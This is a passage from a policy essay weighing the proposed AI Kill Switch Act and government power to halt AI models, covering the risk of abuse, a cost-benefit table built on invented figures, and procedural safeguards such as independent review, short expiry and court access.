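Maldonado expects cautious customers to split their work between suppliers and hesitate to build American models into critical operations. She thinks Chinese developers of open-weight models will benefit. Mondaq's *License To Model* warns companies abroad that they could lose tools they depend on.

None of these warnings includes figures. Anthropic's annualised revenue was still growing in July, so customers apparently didn't leave in large numbers, though some may have added a Chinese model as a backup.

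Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act expect it to attract customers. Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, said, "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." But a hospital in Ottawa might well want somebody to be able to stop a faulty agent and still worry that the US government would use the same power in a trade dispute. Although advance notice and exemptions for allied defenders would reduce that worry, the hospital would still depend on the US government's goodwill.

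### The off switch as a target

CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that a required shutdown mechanism is a deliberate weakness that attackers will try to exploit. The National Security Agency developed the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access, in 1993, and researchers found a serious flaw in it the next year. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) also opposes the AI Kill Switch Act.

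The CyberScoop article acknowledges the comparison is imperfect because the chip exposed private messages, whereas an off switch only makes a service unavailable. It cites no attack on an AI shutdown mechanism. The bill leaves the switch with the developer and gives officials no remote control. Developers of hosted models can already switch them off, as Anthropic did in June, so the bill would probably add little new risk for those models.

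A criminal who stole the right employee's password could shut down a model that thousands of businesses rely on. Requiring two people to approve a shutdown would make this harder. An attacker might also get a model stopped by faking an incident that frightens officials, which is another reason to check the evidence before ordering a shutdown.

### The danger of having no power

Without a proper legal power, officials improvise. When the White House objected to the wider release of Mythos in April, Anthropic held back, though probably no law required it to. *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, by the blogger thezvi, reports the policy analyst Neil Chilson's argument that informal decisions like this can be worse than formal regulation because they favour people with connections. thezvi blames the government's failure to prepare, and thinks a well-designed power over the largest models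 could be the right policy.

The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act make a similar argument, saying that in June the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". That law was poorly suited to the danger because it covered Anthropic's own foreign engineers but not American criminals.

The Cato Institute complains that officials can stop a model today without meeting any threshold, publishing reasons or facing an appeal. It overstates the last point, because Legion LegalTech sued over the June order. Cato presents these gaps as a warning about government power, but they are also a good argument for a statute, since Congress would have to write most of the missing limits.

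The opposite danger is that officials can't act, for example when a small American company ignores a request not to publish the weights of a dangerous model. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article from October, says that no public authority in the United States can lawfully halt a dangerous deployment. Export and nuclear law make that a slight overstatement, but it is nearly true for this company. The article also argues that lawsuits afterwards are no substitute, because nobody could pay for a catastrophe.

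There is no public record of officials trying to stop a domestic release and failing, so this danger, like favouritism, is still hypothetical. But publishing a model's weights is harder to undo than most wrongful stops.

In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take more control of frontier AI in any case. He worries that this control will end up with intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees" unless people design controls that spread power around. If he is right, the main effect of Congress not legislating would be to leave the government's control without the limits a law could set.

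### Comparing the two errors

Officials can stop a model that would have done no harm, or fail to stop one that does a lot of harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a stop costs $50 million a day in lost work and revenue, a severe cyberattack would cost $20 billion, and a stop would halve the chance of such an attack. The table shows the cost of the stop plus the expected cost of an attack.

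| Chance of an attack without a stop | No stop | 7-day stop | 30-day stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.2 billion | $0.45 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 5% | $1 billion | $0.85 billion | $2 billion |
| 20% | $4 billion | $2.35 billion | $3.5 billion |

At a 1% chance, officials should leave the model alone. At 5%, a week's stop is worth it but a month's is not. At 20%, either is better than nothing. In general, a stop is worthwhile if

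chance of harm × share of the harm prevented × size of the harm > cost per day × number of days

With these figures, the chance of an attack has to be above 3.5% to justify a one-week stop and above 15% to justify a one-month stop. The table is based on the assumption that a longer stop prevents no more harm than a short one. If defenders use the extra weeks to fix their systems, the longer stop does prevent more harm, and a month might be the better choice.

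The share of harm a stop would prevent matters just as much. If attackers can get nearly the same help elsewhere, a stop might prevent only 5% of the expected harm, and even a week's stop would be worthwhile only if the chance of attack were at least 35%. This is why Anthropic's claim that other models found the same flaws was so important in June.

Another problem is that when the possible harm is very large, even a tiny chance of it can justify a stop. If a pandemic would cost $2 trillion and a stop would halve the chance of it, a month's stop is worthwhile at a chance of just 0.15%. Officials could hardly ever rule out a chance that small, so they could use this reasoning to stop almost any model with extensive knowledge of biology. A law therefore needs to require some actual evidence, such as a test in which people used the model to do something they otherwise couldn't.

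The calculation also leaves out lost trust and lost reports, and it assumes that officials estimate the chance honestly. Officials will tend to stop models too often if they would be blamed for an attack but not for a company's lost sales, and they may stop models too rarely if they want the industry's support.

### What each safeguard would do

Conner accepts that Congress may need to let the president restrict models temporarily. He wants disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override no matter which legal authority officials use. The table lists these alongside the other main proposals.

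| Safeguard | Helps most against | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Retaliation and weak evidence | False reasons, and evidence that officials keep classified |
| Published standards | Favouritism and political conditions | New dangers that the standards don't cover |
| Short expiry | Long mistakes, and a government keeping a model for itself | Repeated renewals, and damage in the first days |
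| Independent technical review | Stopping a safe model | Bad motives, when the danger is real |
| Fast access to a court | Retaliation and orders without legal authority | Companies that are afraid to sue |
| Override by Congress | Long-running abuse | Any stop that ends before Congress votes |

Independent review probably does the most good for its cost, because officials would have to ignore test results to stop a safe model as punishment for a company or to spare a dangerous one as a favor to a friend. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan, would leave much of this work to private bodies. He argues in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that a licensing agency would concentrate too much power and attract political pressure from both the industry and its opponents.

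A court can only help against a wrongful order if it rules quickly. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, asking the department to reconsider an order doesn't pause the order, and the bill sets no deadline for judges to rule. A developer may also choose not to sue so that it stays on good terms with officials, so Congress could let customers sue too.

Congress would find it hard to override an order to stop a model if the president supported the order. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't cancel an executive decision just by voting to do so. It has to pass a law, which the president can veto. Overcoming a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives after their landslide in November. Congress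 could avoid this problem by making every order lapse after, say, 60 days unless both chambers vote to extend it, but a divided Congress might then let a justified order lapse.

All six safeguards apply only to formal orders. Officials could still make requests by phone, and a new stop power would make those requests harder to refuse. A law could require officials to record every request to delay or change a model, and to publish the record after the model is released. A company punished for refusing would then have some evidence to show a judge.
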